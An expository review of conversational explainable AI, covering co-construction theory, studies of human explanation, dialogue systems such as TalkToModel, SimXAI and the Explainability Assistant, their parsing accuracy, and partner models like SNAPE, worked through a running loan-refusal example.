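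This is why they call the explanandum a moving target. They claim that what needs explaining may not exist until the two parties start talking, and that the conversation helps settle what it is. This goes further than saying that people ask follow-up questions. It is plausible for the jobseeker but fits the loan less well, since the bank refused the applicant before anyone discussed it, and the conversation can settle only which question about the refusal to answer. Most of what follows needs only the weaker claim that conversation settles which question to answer.

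Tim Miller's review of the social sciences had already made conversation central to explanation. Miller distinguished a cognitive process from a social one. In the cognitive process, the explainer works out the causes of an event and selects a few based on what the other person finds surprising, because people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. In the social process, the explainer passes this knowledge on until the other person has enough to understand the causes. Rohlfing and colleagues accept that explaining involves this transfer, but regard it as only one part of a longer joint activity in which the user also helps decide what the explainer should explain.

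### The gap between estimate and goal

The theory centers on two activities, monitoring and scaffolding. The clerk monitors the applicant by watching for a question, a frown or a wrong conclusion. Rohlfing and colleagues cite an experiment by Clark and Krych in which one person told another how to build Lego models. Pairs who could not monitor each other at all made eight times as many errors as pairs who could. Building Lego differs from understanding a decision, and Rohlfing and colleagues say researchers still have to verify the effect for explanations.

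The idea of scaffolding comes from studies of adults helping children with tasks that the children can't quite do alone. The adult breaks the task into steps, helps with the ones the child can nearly manage, and stops helping as the child learns. To do this, the adult has to know both how the task works and how far the child has got.

Rohlfing and colleagues express the process in symbols, where ER is the explainer, EE the explainee (the user) and t a moment in the conversation.

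| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C_EE[t] | what the user understands of the explanandum at time t |
| M_ER(C_EE[t]) | the explainer's estimate of what the user understands |
| G_ER[t] | what the explainer wants the user to understand |

The explainer cannot observe C_EE[t] and has to infer it from what the user says and does. The quantity that guides the conversation is therefore the gap between the goal and the estimate:

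$$\Delta\bigl(G_{ER}[t],\;M_{ER}(C_{EE}[t])\bigr)$$

Monitoring keeps the estimate up to date, and scaffolding is meant to narrow the gap. In these terms, personalisation sets M_ER only once, before the explanation begins.

Suppose the applicant asks the clerk why the bank refused her. He assumes that she knows only the outcome and wants her to know which factors mattered most, so he tells her that her income and her debt each lowered her score by 0.175, compared with a typical customer.

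She replies that she would only get to 0.475 without the debt, so she won't bother paying it off. Her reply changes both the estimate and the goal. The clerk now thinks she knows what weighed most but has mistaken the debt's attribution for the amount her score would rise without it. He also realises she wants to know what would get her approved, which he had not set out to explain. The gap may now be wider than when she walked in, although she has learned something. He runs the model with a typical customer's debt and tells her she would score 0.55, which is enough. He leaves out her income for now because one change is easier to follow than two.

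She asks whether her debt counts for more because she earns so little. She could not have asked that at the start, and the clerk can tell from her question that she has nearly understood the interaction. He confirms that the debt subtracts 0.25 at her income and would subtract 0.10 at a typical income. Then he asks what she would expect if both her income and her debt were typical. If she says that the combined gain won't be the sum of the two separate gains of 0.25, she no longer needs his help on this point.

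The notation also shows how such a conversation can go wrong. What matters is C_EE[t], but the gap is calculated from the clerk's estimate of it. If the applicant had kept her sum to herself and said "OK, I see", the clerk could have estimated the gap to be zero while she went home with the wrong idea. The clerk can also close the gap by lowering his goal and deciding that it is enough for her to know that she was refused because of her finances.

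Rohlfing and colleagues do not say how to calculate any of this. Anyone who builds such a system has to decide which signals reveal understanding, how the explainer compares the estimate with the goal, and when the goal should change. The notation is also more one-sided than the theory, because only the explainer has a goal and an estimate of the other party. In the theory, user and explainer scaffold each other. The applicant's question about her low income, for example, helps the clerk as much as his figures help her.

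### Roles and expectations

The theory of Rohlfing and colleagues has two levels. The lower one, the micro level, covers what happens from one turn to the next. On the macro level, explaining is a social practice, a familiar routine that people know how to take part in before they meet. Linguists divide this routine into five jobs: establishing that the topic matters, settling what needs explaining, going through the causes or procedures, closing the explanation, and returning to ordinary talk. Miller's transfer of knowledge belongs to the third job.

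The routine comes with roles, and people expect one party to know more and the other to ask. They also have expectations about who may interrupt, how long the conversation should take and what the less knowledgeable party should do in return. For example, she will at some point feel pressure to show that she has understood. The parties can confirm or change these expectations as they talk.

Rohlfing and colleagues concede that their formalisation leaves out this level, which the clerk's estimate depends on. A colleague who says "OK, thank you" has probably followed, but an applicant who feels that the bank is judging her may say it because she wants to leave. The goal also depends on roles. A debt adviser and a bank employee could have the same conversation with the applicant about her score, but they would want her to understand different things.

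### How people explain things to one another

The theory rests on claims about human conversation, which researchers can check against recordings. For *Exploring Monological and Dialogical Phases in Naturally Occurring Explanations*, Fisher, Lohmer and colleagues (2022) recorded eleven consultations at a children's hospital clinic in Germany, in which doctors explained a planned operation, mostly to parents or other guardians. The researchers divided the talk into monological phases, in which one person speaks and the others say at most "mhm", and dialogical phases, in which they take turns.

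Monologue took up 73.5% of the time on average, and between 58% and 91% in individual consultations. The doctor always began with a monologue, but in eight of the eleven consultations it was not the longest phase, and monologue and dialogue alternated to the end. Explanatory software is usually designed differently: the program gives its explanation, and then the user can ask questions. The guardians and children started 52 of the 78 dialogical phases but only 10 of the 85 monological ones, and 8 of those 10 came from a single consultation. In one case a doctor was describing how he would set a broken bone and fix it with wires when the listener asked whether a colleague hadn't already tried to set it. The doctor confirmed this and explained why the first attempt had achieved little and why the break might shift further, none of which he had mentioned in his monologue.

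Fisher and colleagues interpret all this as co-construction, even the monologues, because a doctor relies on the listener's "mhm" to carry on. Almost any conversation would meet that standard. The broken bone is better evidence, but the study records who spoke and when, and does not test what anyone understood. It also cannot show the explanandum changing, because the researchers analysed only the talk about the operation, which was the topic from the outset. The guardians had to consent at the end, which may be why the doctors talked so much.

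Madumal, Miller and colleagues had earlier looked for the structure of explanatory conversations in a much larger and more mixed collection, in *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They thought that existing models, such as Walton's, were idealised and lacked data. They took 398 explanations from journalists' interviews, Supreme Court hearings, question sessions on Reddit and chatbot conversations, and labelled each part by hand, for instance as a why-question or a counter-argument. They used the order of the parts to draw up a protocol that specifies which move can follow which. After a question, the explainer either explains or asks for clarification. The user can then accept the explanation, ask a follow-up question or dispute the explanation. A dispute opens an argument within the explanation, after which the parties can go back to explaining.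 In a laboratory test with 14 people, 101 conversations with a simulated agent followed the protocol closely.

The applicant who objects that she has already repaid a third of her debts is starting such an argument. A system that only answers questions cannot respond to her objection, so the protocol improves on question and answer. But it covers only the order of moves. A program could make every permitted move without estimating what the user understands, which would be free-form dialogue without co-construction. People may also argue less than the transcripts suggest, because more than a third of the explanations came from Supreme Court hearings, where judges are expected to challenge what lawyers tell them.

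In *Informing Design and Research Concerning Conversationally Explainable AI Systems*, Berman and Howes (2026) had 74 people explain an AI model's predictions to each other. Each participant rated ten short pieces of music, and a simple statistical model predicted their personality from the ratings. Participants then chatted in pairs. One of them, the operator, could see the other's results, along with charts of how each musical preference had contributed, and had to explain them. The 35 conversations contained 779 utterances. The predictions themselves came up for explanation in only 13 conversations, and most participants were well educated, so the study can show what people sometimes do but not how often they do it.

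The operators mostly gave reasons without the rule connecting them to the result. One told a partner that a low score for openness came from not preferring "high-energy, loud music", without stating the implied rule that people who like such music are more open. Listeners usually seemed to fill in the missing rule themselves. Berman found the same habit among medical experts explaining their own judgements. Sometimes an operator also stated the rule, such as that openness goes with liking acoustic music. Stating the rule is harder for a program when the model it explains is opaque. A SHAP value concerns one prediction, and Berman and Howes doubt that methods like SHAP and LIME can generally supply such rules. If they are right, adding a chat interface to an attribution method will not be enough to make it explain things as people do.

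Operators also corrected false assumptions. One respondent asked why they were neurotic, and the operator pointed out that their score was minus 1.2. The respondent concluded that they were not neurotic, and the operator agreed. This is a small example of co-construction, because the question had a false premise and the two of them corrected it together. A menu of questions would not have let the respondent ask this, so the mistaken belief would have gone unnoticed.

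### Can a machine be a partner?

Rohlfing and colleagues describe explainer and user as social agents with their own goals and expectations, who come to an agreement as they talk. In *Can AI explain AI?*, Klowait, Erofeeva and colleagues (2024) argue that an exchange of words becomes a conversation through what the participants do with it, so whether a program can be such an agent does not depend on the program itself. People have treated even very simple chatbots as full partners in conversation.

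Klowait and colleagues gave 77 participants a split screen and usually no more than 20 minutes to work out what was going on. On the left, cartoon cats learned over many generations to dodge falling hot dogs, and sliders controlled the simulation. On the right was a chatbot based on GPT-4, with information about the simulation, including its source code. The researchers found that the chatbot served as an explainer only when participants treated it as one. A married couple wondered which side the AI was on, and the husband asked the chatbot whom it wanted to win. It replied that it had no preferences and that the aim was to watch the cats, "controlled by an AI", get better at dodging. The wife read out the part about the cats and concluded that the AI was playing for them. Two other participants built a careful experimental routine on the belief that the reset button locked in their slider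 settings, when it actually restored the defaults.

These are close readings of a few fragments that the researchers considered typical, so they don't show how common such episodes were. They do support the point that a user has to accept a machine as a partner before it can act as one. But the framework also requires an explainer who estimates what the user understands and acts on that estimate. This chatbot had no way to detect what the two participants believed about the reset button unless they typed it, whereas a person looking over their shoulders would have noticed within a minute. The chatbot also only responded to messages, and took between 10 and 30 seconds to do so.

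Those were limits of a 2023 design, and a program could in principle monitor the sliders and comment on them. The definitions of M_ER, G_ER and the gap do not require a mind, so a program that kept a reliable estimate and adjusted its help accordingly would satisfy them. This would not give it aims of its own, as the theory's social agents have, but that may matter less to the applicant than whether she can get her misunderstanding corrected. She may even benefit from talking to something less than a full partner. Rohlfing and colleagues mention a study in which students asked more questions when they learned with a robot than with a human teacher, and suggest that people may feel less pressure to appear to understand when no person is watching.

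### Should machines explain as people do?

Madumal and colleagues think it is easier for an AI system to imitate human explanation than for people to get used to something unfamiliar. People already attribute beliefs and intentions to machines, so they will probably expect human-like explanations from them. This argument about convenience is reasonable, but it assumes that human explanations are worth imitating, which the conversations about music and personality give some reason to doubt.

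The operators sometimes got the content of an explanation wrong, and sometimes failed at monitoring too. The operator who attributed low openness to a dislike of loud music had misread the charts. The model had inferred that this respondent liked loud music and counted that against openness. The respondent was puzzled, because none of the pieces had seemed loud, but answered "ok, I see". Another operator attributed a slightly negative neuroticism score to the respondent's lukewarm feelings about death metal, although the model did not consider genres. When one respondent wrote that it was hard to see what in the music had led to a zero for extraversion, the operator took this for disagreement with the result and asked no further questions.

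People may also have aims other than understanding when they explain something. Kary Främling observed in a talk at the meeting in Japan that people explaining their reasoning often want to convince the listener that it was rational. A bank's program that imitated this would defend the bank's decisions.

Berman and Howes handle the problem by rewriting the conversations as if a program had been the explainer. They corrected explanations in which an operator had contradicted the model, and they left reasons that operators had made up out of the program's repertoire. If a user asks whether growling vocals explain the score, the program replies that it doesn't understand what "growling" means in this context. This is sensible, but the standard no longer comes from human conversation alone. The researchers added a rule that an explanation must reflect how the model works, and gave it priority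 over what people said.

Doctors talk for three quarters of a consultation, but it would take an experiment to find out whether parents understand more that way. Human conversations are good evidence of what people ask and which shortcuts they can follow, but much weaker evidence of what a truthful answer is.

### Does the user get the answer she wants?

If the user and the explainer decide together what to explain and how, the user's wishes might influence the explanation she gets. An applicant who is sure that the bank counts her postcode against her could steer the conversation until it seems to confirm this. One who hopes that a small repayment would be enough to change the decision could push for that answer.

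The customer may choose the question but not the result. She and the clerk can negotiate whether to talk about her debt, her income or her postcode, but with a typical customer's debt the model returns 0.55 whatever she hopes for. The operators who corrected false assumptions kept to this division. A respondent who listened to a lot of heavy metal asked whether loud, fast music was related to the score. The operator reported the model's inference that the respondent seemed to prefer slower and quieter music, and the respondent laughed that this was the complete opposite.

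This reply works for single answers but less well for the conversation as a whole. An applicant who asks only about her income will get true answers but may never hear about her debt. The explainer can bring it up, which is a reason to let both sides start new topics, as the doctors and guardians did. The user's interpretation is harder to control. The chatbot in the cat example said outright that it had no preferences, and the wife still concluded that the AI had taken a side.

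The framework has its own weakness, because it lets the explainer's goal change during the conversation and gives no rule for when it may. Rohlfing and colleagues have a good reason to allow this, since they think partial understanding is often enough for what someone needs to do and more information can be worse than less. But an explainer can then lower its goal to whatever the user is happy to believe. If the bank judges its program by how many applicants say they are satisfied, it will reward the program for doing this. A better check is to have the applicant predict her score with one entry changed and then run the model, since the result does not depend on what she or the explainer would prefer.

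## How a dialogue system answers questions about a model

To check the applicant's prediction against the explained model, a dialogue system first has to turn her words into an input for that model and run it. The bank clerk understood her without effort, but the system has to work out from her sentence which entry to change. Most of the engineering goes into this step, because the explanations usually come from ready-made methods such as SHAP.

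### One question, from words to reply

In the loan example, suppose the applicant earns 24,000 euros a year and owes 20,000, while the baseline customer earns 40,000 and owes 5,000. The model uses the same simple formula as before, so her score changes linearly as her debt falls from 20,000 to 5,000 euros. She still scores 0.30 and needs 0.50.

She types, "What if I only owed 5,000?" The system has to recognise that she is asking what would happen if her debt changed, rather than why the bank refused her. It then chooses an operation, here running the model being explained again with one entry changed, and fills in the arguments: whose application, which feature and what value. The model returns 0.55. The system puts this into a sentence that ideally repeats the assumptions: with a debt of 5,000 and her income and credit history unchanged, she would score 0.55 and the bank would approve her.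 Finally, it stores what it did, because her next question will probably depend on it.

Suppose she then asks, "And if my credit history were normal?" She may mean this instead of the lower debt or in addition to it. With her real debt, the model gives 0.35 and the bank refuses her; with the debt kept at 5,000, it gives 0.60 and the bank approves her. Both results are correct for their inputs, so unless the reply includes the debt it assumed, she can't tell whether the system answered the question she meant.

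In *SIMXAI*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a mistake of this kind in TalkToModel, a system that later designers often compare with their own. A user asked what a diabetes model would predict if a patient's glucose were 50, then asked, "What if it was 105?" TalkToModel left the glucose at 50, set the patient's body mass index to 105 and changed its answer from no diabetes to diabetes.

### Which method answers which question

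A system needs a list of the questions people ask, and the methods that can answer them, to choose an operation. Most of these systems use the XAI Question Bank, which Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) compiled in *Questioning the AI*. They first worked out which question each kind of explanation could answer, then interviewed 20 designers at IBM about what users of their products wanted to know. The interviews yielded 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted their existing categories. They set aside 22 of the rest as specific to one product and sorted the other 24 into five new forms of question. Because they started from the methods, the bank leans towards questions that existing methods can answer, though the interviews partly corrected this.

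Four of its nine original categories concern the model in general: its training data, output, performance and overall logic. The other five concern a single decision. The table matches the categories with methods, following Liao and colleagues and a later guide for product teams, *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021).

| Type of question | The applicant's version | Suitable method | Answer in the loan example |
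|---|---|---|---|
| Why | Why did the bank refuse me? | feature attribution, such as LIME or SHAP | income −0.175, debt −0.175, credit history −0.05 |
| Why not | Why didn't the bank approve me? | contrastive explanation, which names the features that stand in the way | her low income combined with her high debt |
| What if | What if I owed 10,000? | running the model with that change | 0.47, still a refusal |
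| How to be that | What would get me approved? | search for counterfactuals, for example with the program DiCE | a debt of 8,000, or an income of 36,800, or a debt of 12,500 with an income of 32,000 |
| How to still be this | What could change without affecting the refusal? | search for conditions that guarantee the result, for example with the program Anchors | any credit history between hers and the baseline customer's |

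The "what if" row shows whether paying off half her debt would have been enough. The last type of question is more useful once she has the loan than while she is trying to get a refusal overturned. If she had reduced her debt to 5,000, she could ask how much she might borrow again without losing the approval, and the answer would be 3,000.

A user's words do not always determine which type of explanation they want. Liao and colleagues list attributions, rules, similar cases and counterfactuals as possible answers to "why". Glass-Box, the voice device from 2018, answered "Why?" with the shortest set of changes that would reverse the decision, whereas TalkToModel answers it with attributions. The designers make this choice before anyone asks a question. One of the IBM designers, who worked on a supply-chain tool, explained that users can do nothing about a predicted delay if the cause is the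 weather, but a smaller problem might need only a quick phone call. An applicant who asks why the bank refused her may likewise want to know what she can do about it.

Some questions fit a category, but the method for that category doesn't answer them usefully. For the later guide, the researchers joined a team building a system to predict which patients were at risk of events such as unplanned hospital admissions, and collected 54 questions from nine doctors and research nurses. One participant asked what had been done in the "success stories" among patients with the same risk profile. Liao and colleagues classify this as a "how to be that" question. But a counterfactual would list changes to the patient's record that lower the predicted risk, while the participant wanted to know which care had worked. Similarly, if the applicant asks what people like her did to get a loan, a counterfactual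 search will give her a debt target that perhaps nobody like her ever reached.

### A grammar and a trained parser

In *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) present a system that translates each of the user's sentences into a short program. Each program combines operations from a set of about two dozen, such as selecting cases, changing a feature, returning a probability, computing an attribution or finding patterns in the model's errors. "What if I only owed 5,000?" becomes three operations, which select her application, set the debt to 5,000 and return the probability. Because operations combine, the designers do not have to anticipate every question.

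A grammar defines which programs are valid, and the system adapts it to each dataset. If a bank's data contain only income, debt and credit history, for example, no valid program can mention a postcode. To train the parser, which translates questions into programs, Slack and colleagues wrote sentences with gaps and paired them with the corresponding programs. The system fills the gaps with the dataset's feature names and values, which typically produces 20,000 to 40,000 training pairs, and fine-tunes a language model called T5 on them. When the parser writes a program, the software sets the probability of any word that would break the grammar to zero. The program will therefore always run, but it may answer a different question from the one the user asked.

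Two operations handle context by looking up the last selection of cases and the user's last request. If that selection referred to an earlier one, the system follows the references until it has the complete selection. It replies by filling templates with the results and repeats the conditions in the reply. In one example, a user asks about people over 30 whose body mass index rises by 10, and the system states both conditions before giving the percentages.

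Slack and colleagues report that their grammar covers 30 of 31 questions from the question bank, after leaving out questions about the social setting, such as what results other people get with the model. The figure measures only whether the grammar has a program for each question. The parser may still misinterpret a user's phrasing.

TalkToModel also chooses the attribution method, unless the user asks for a particular one. It computes SHAP and four versions of LIME with different widths, then tests which of them best picks out the features the model reacts to. The score for an attribution φ is

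$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|f(x)-f(x+\varepsilon_n\odot m_k)\bigr|$$

where f is the explained model, x the input, and m_k marks the k features with the largest attributions, ignoring their signs. The software adds small random amounts ε to those features only, runs the model N = 10,000 times and averages how far the output moves. It repeats this for k from 1 up to half the number of features and adds up the averages. The method with the highest total wins, and if two are within 0.01 of each other, the system prefers the one that is more stable under small changes to the input.

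This test depends on which features rank first, but not on the size or direction of their attributions. In the loan example, SHAP gives income and debt −0.175 each, and a narrow LIME fit gives them −0.25 each. Both methods rank the same two features joint first, so the test cannot distinguish between the methods, even though they would lead the applicant to opposite conclusions. Removing the SHAP value for debt raises her score to 0.475, which means a refusal. Removing the LIME value raises it to 0.55, which means an approval and happens to be correct.

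### From prompt chains to function calls

Adapting TalkToModel to a new dataset means generating training pairs and fine-tuning the parser again. A general-purpose language model doesn't need this if the developers explain the task in the prompt. LLMCheckup, a 2024 system for examining language models, takes this approach. Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues (2026) write in *Explainability Assistant* that LLMCheckup calls explanation methods through a chain of prompts, with the answer to each prompt feeding into the next. In such a chain, the language model might first identify the type of question the applicant asked, then identify the feature and value she mentioned, and finally decide how to word the result. Each step is a small task for the language model, but an early mistake carries through to the end.

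The Explainability Assistant replaces the chain with function calling. For each function, the developers specify its name, what it does and which arguments it needs. The language model receives these specifications together with the user's message and the conversation so far. It returns the name of a function with its arguments filled in, and ordinary software runs the function. In the chat system by Xuan and colleagues, a language model similarly selects SHAP or another tool from a fixed set.

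Krjutškov and colleagues built their dialogue system for people who manage the electricity consumption of an office building. Its 20 functions include SHAP, counterfactuals from DiCE and what-if runs. In one test case, a user who has just looked at record 38 asks, "What is the prediction and how to change it?" The language model must return two function calls, one for the prediction and one for counterfactuals, each with the number 38. It must also briefly state what it is about to do, so that the user can catch a misunderstanding. The researchers argue that function calls are more predictable than prompt chains, which is plausible, but they did not test LLMCheckup on their own questions.

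*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) describes a later version, which explains a model that predicts heart disease. The language model generates function calls, the hospital's own software runs them, and templates display the results. Because the language model never receives the results, it cannot misreport them, and the company that runs it does not receive patient records.

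The drawback is that the stored conversation contains the user's requests and the function calls but none of the answers. Suppose the loan applicant used such a system, saw an attribution chart and typed, "What if I halved the biggest one?" She would have to name the feature, because the language model would have no record of which one ranked first in the chart. The system could point out that 0.47 is just short of what she needs only if a template included that comparison.

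SimXAI, the system by Nguyen and colleagues, has 11 functions, one that returns the prediction and ten based on the question bank. For each message, a fairly small language model decides whether it needs a function, picks one and looks for the arguments. If an argument is missing, it searches the earlier conversation, then asks the user if it still can't find it. So if an applicant types "What if I paid some of it off?", it should ask how much. SimXAI passes the function's result back to the language model, which writes the reply. Users can therefore ask follow-up questions about the answers, but the language model can also alter them.

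Nguyen and colleagues designed SimXAI to replace only the conversational part of an existing system and keep its explanation methods. They tried this with three older systems, all of which had failed on simple follow-up questions. One, XAgent, told a user that he would not get a loan. When he asked "Why?", it replied that it was not sure it had understood and offered him a list of other questions. When SimXAI handled the conversation with the same explanation methods, he got a graph of the features that mattered most.

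### How often the systems recognise the question

Researchers test this step by comparing the program or function call a system produces with the one a person marked as correct. They call the proportion of matches parsing accuracy.

| System | Test questions | Number | Correct (%) | What had to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TalkToModel | diabetes | 190 | 76.8 | whole program |
| TalkToModel | criminal defendants | 146 | 66.4 | whole program |
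| TalkToModel | German loans | 200 | 63.5 | whole program |
| Explainability Assistant | electricity use | 100 | 74 to 94 | functions and arguments |
| Explainability Assistant | heart disease | 343 | 72 to 90 | functions and arguments |
| SimXAI | single questions | 462 | 86 | function only |
| SimXAI | questions within conversations | 97 | 88 to 96 | function only |

The rows for TalkToModel show its best parser. The ranges for the Explainability Assistant cover different language models, and the last range covers three sets of conversations.

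Krjutškov and colleagues compare their 94% accuracy with TalkToModel's 76.8%. If errors were independent, a system with 76.8% accuracy would answer every question in a five-question conversation correctly only 27% of the time, compared with 73% for one with 94% accuracy. With TalkToModel's 63.5% accuracy on loans, the chance would be 10%.

But these figures come from different tests. Slack and colleagues wrote 50 questions for each dataset, paid crowd workers to reword each one eight times, and discarded rewordings that changed the meaning. For the Explainability Assistant, the researchers wrote 20 questions, used language models to generate 80 more from those examples, and checked the generated questions by hand. Language models may well phrase questions more predictably than crowd workers. The 94% is also the best of four results. With GPT-5-mini, the same system reached 74% on the same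 questions, no better than TalkToModel on diabetes. Krjutškov and colleagues credit the improvement to both function calling and better language models, and their results suggest the choice of language model matters a lot.

Exact matching can also be too strict, since a program that reaches the right answer by another route counts as wrong. In a user study of TalkToModel, Slack and colleagues counted only 6 failures in more than 1,000 messages, and most of the failures were on requests such as "more description". Those users were looking up answers to set questions, though, and the parser does worse on combinations of operations it has not seen in training. On the loan data, it got 44.6% of questions with unseen combinations right, compared with 74.6% of those with combinations it had seen. One of the harder test questions is how likely certain people would be to count as a good credit risk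 if they were not unemployed, and why.

SimXAI's scores are also too high because Nguyen and colleagues checked only whether the system chose the right function. TalkToModel's mistake with the glucose of 105 would pass that check, because it was right to run the model on changed patient data but made the wrong change.

The heart-disease benchmark is the most informative of these tests because Barbu and colleagues report the results separately for ten kinds of situation. In one kind, the user's request conflicts with the earlier conversation, and the system should ask for clarification instead of calling a function. The language model with the best overall score, a version of Google's Gemma 4, handled 87% of these cases correctly, while the next two overall handled 20% and 13%. When the system had to carry a detail over from an earlier message, those two were correct in 95% of cases and the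 Gemma model in 71%. The Gemma model tends to ask for clarification, sometimes unnecessarily, while the other two tend to act on the most likely meaning. If the applicant asks about a normal credit history after changing her debt, an unnecessary question takes her a few seconds to answer, but a wrong guess can make the system report an approval instead of a refusal.

Some of the language models also filled in missing details without telling the user. When a user had not named a patient, these models called the function for patient 0 or patient 1. A bank's system that did this would answer an applicant's question by explaining someone else's application.

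### The rest of the loan conversation

Suppose the bank's system parses everything correctly. The applicant has learned that she would score 0.55 with a debt of 5,000. She objects that she repaid a third of her 20,000 debt in the spring. The system corrects the entry to about 13,300 and reports a score of 0.41, which is still a refusal. To find out which of her three entries she should worry about, she asks how her original application would score with each entry in turn replaced by the baseline customer's value.

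| Entry changed | New score | Decision | Gain | Reduction shown in the SHAP chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| debt | 0.55 | approve | 0.25 | 0.175 |
| income | 0.55 | approve | 0.25 | 0.175 |
| credit history | 0.35 | refuse | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The chart ranked the features correctly, but she could not tell from it that changing her debt or income alone would be enough. The answers show this, and also that improving her credit history would not get her the loan. For credit history, the gain matches the attribution because this feature does not interact with the others, but she could not have known in advance which bars she could safely subtract.

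She got these answers because she asked for them. Another applicant, worried about an old missed payment, might ask only about her credit history, learn that the bank would still refuse her, and give up. The reply would be true, but she would never learn that her debt was the better place to start. The first applicant's questions also changed only one entry at a time, so she can't tell from the three answers what happens when two entries change together. Three features give only eight combinations of her values and the baseline customer's, but 20 features give more than a million, too many to ask about one at a time.

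Asking what would get her approved is more efficient, because the system then searches for suitable changes itself. But she has to know she can ask this, and the search may return changes that are no use to her. Barbu and colleagues restricted their counterfactuals to the range of values found in the training data so that the hypothetical patients would be plausible, but a counterfactual within that range could still require a patient to be ten years younger.

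Some systems therefore suggest questions. TalkToModel ends one of its replies by asking whether the user wants a closer look at the rules it just listed. The heart-disease version of the Explainability Assistant uses a second program to propose follow-up questions based on the conversation so far. For the applicant who asked only about her credit history, such a program could suggest a question about her debt. It would do so because debt had not come up, whether or not she had misunderstood anything.

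### Decisions made by a whole pipeline

When the applicant objected that she had already repaid a third of her debt, the system could rerun the model with the new figure, but it could not tell her where the old one came from. The bank might have bought it from a credit agency in January, or a program might have misread a scanned statement. SHAP, counterfactuals and what-if runs all take the entries on the form as given. They explain how the model got from those entries to the score, but the decision also depends on the steps before and after, including the rule that a score of 0.50 is enough.

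Provenance is the record of which data went into those steps, where they came from and what each program did to them. In *Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance*, Kalo, Guha and colleagues (2025) present a prototype chatbot that answers questions from such a record. The chatbot explains a system that learns to describe a category from examples that belong to it and examples that don't. Another program extracts these examples from source texts. The chatbot adds the data sources, the extraction procedure and the conversation so far to a language model's prompt. The language model then answers from this material and its general knowledge.

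In one test conversation about the category "actors who have won an Oscar", the chatbot named Leonardo DiCaprio and Meryl Streep as positive examples and Keanu Reeves and Harrison Ford as negative ones. When asked about actors who had won an Oscar for something other than acting, it replied that the record did not cover this. This answer is useful because it shows the user the limits of the evidence. A loan applicant could similarly learn that her debt figure dated from January and that nobody had updated it since.

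The chatbot, however, has no functions to call. When the user asked how the system would treat an actor who had only been nominated, the language model inferred the answer from the examples, without running anything to check it. A bank would need access to both the record, to find out where the 20,000 came from, and the model, to calculate what the correct figure would change.

Kalo and colleagues call their goal co-construction, but the prototype is closer to free-form dialogue because it keeps a history of the conversation without separately estimating what the user understands. They tested it with language models instead of human users. The models played six characters, such as a curious citizen and a sceptical data expert, in three-turn conversations, and another language model graded the results from 1 to 5. Average grades were between 4.2 and 5.0 for correctness and between 3.2 and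 4.0 for engagement. The explanations seemed to work better for the technical characters, and Kalo and colleagues think this may be because the subject is technical. The test can't show whether real people would follow the explanations, and the researchers caution that their characters do not replace human behaviour.

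## How a system tracks and adapts to what the user understands

A stored conversation contains the applicant's questions and the system's replies, but not how she understood those replies. To build an explanation with her, the system also needs a model of what she understands (a partner model), a rule for updating that model whenever she says or does something, and a policy that uses it to choose the next move.

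For the loan chart, the partner model could be a list of points, each with a number for how likely she is to understand it. The points would include what the bars compare her with, why she can't subtract a bar to predict her new score, and how the gains from lower debt and higher income overlap. If a number is low, the system can explain that point for the first time, rephrase it, give an example or compare it with something familiar. It can also ask a question to check her understanding, or stop once all the numbers are high enough.

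### How much a reply reveals

Suppose the system has just explained the overlap and puts the chance that she has grasped it at 0.40. It asks her a check question like the clerk's: with a typical debt and income, would her score rise by the two separate gains added together, by more, or by less? The right answer is "less". Suppose also that people who have grasped the point answer correctly with probability 0.9, and people who haven't guess correctly with probability 0.3. If she answers correctly, Bayes' rule gives the new estimate:

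$$\frac{0.40\times 0.9}{0.40\times 0.9+0.60\times 0.3}=\frac{0.36}{0.54}\approx 0.67$$

If the system asks nothing and she just says "okay", the same calculation applies with different probabilities. People who understand a point might say "okay" with probability 0.8, and people who don't might say it with probability 0.6, because they are polite or want to move on. The estimated probability that she understands then rises only to 0.32/0.68, or about 0.47.

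These numbers are invented, but the reason for the difference is general. A reply is informative to the extent that people who understand and people who don't would reply differently. Someone who has grasped the point is three times as likely to give the correct answer as someone who hasn't, but only a third more likely to say "okay." She would have to say "okay" four times to raise the estimate as far as one correct answer does, and even that assumes each "okay" is new evidence, which it isn't if she says it every time out of habit.

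The system should therefore ask questions that people are unlikely to get right by luck or politeness. If the applicant had to name her new score instead of choosing from three options, someone who hadn't understood might be right only one time in ten. A correct answer would then raise the system's estimate of the probability that she understood from 0.40 to 0.86.

Check questions take time and can feel like an exam, so the system should ask one only when the answer could change what it does next. If it moves on once its estimate of the user's understanding passes 0.75, waiting for an "okay" is pointless, because the estimate will be 0.47 if she says it and 0.25 if she doesn't, and the system will keep explaining either way. A single answer to the question with three options can't raise the estimate above 0.75 either, but an answer to the question about the score can.

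### SNAPE, step by step

In *SNAPE*, Robrecht and Kopp (2023) describe a program with a partner model and a policy for choosing explanatory moves. The program explains the board game Quarto rather than an AI decision. In Quarto, players try to complete a row of four pieces, and each player's opponent picks the piece they must place next.

The program works from a list of single facts, such as that Quarto has a game board. The facts are sorted into blocks, and a plan puts the blocks in a loose order. Within a block, the state consists of all its facts and the user's level of understanding of each, which is blank until the program has mentioned the fact. The program's possible actions are to provide a new fact or to deepen one it has already mentioned by repeating it in other words, adding a detail or giving an example.

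Before it speaks, the program forecasts what each of these moves would do. The forecast uses two more numbers from the partner model, the listener's expertise E and attentiveness A, both between 0 and 1. If a deepening move gets through to the listener, the level of understanding u rises to

$$u'=u+\frac{1-u}{c}\cdot\frac{k+E}{2}$$

where c is the complexity of the fact and k depends on the move. The chance of getting through is A multiplied by another constant for the move, q. The table shows the forecasts for a simple fact (c = 1) that stands at 0.60, for a listener whose expertise and attentiveness are both 0.3.

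| Move | k | q | Chance of getting through | New level of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| repeat in other words | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| add a detail | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| give an example | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.84 |

Robrecht and Kopp set these constants by hand, assuming that an example takes more effort to follow than a repetition but teaches the listener more if she understands it.

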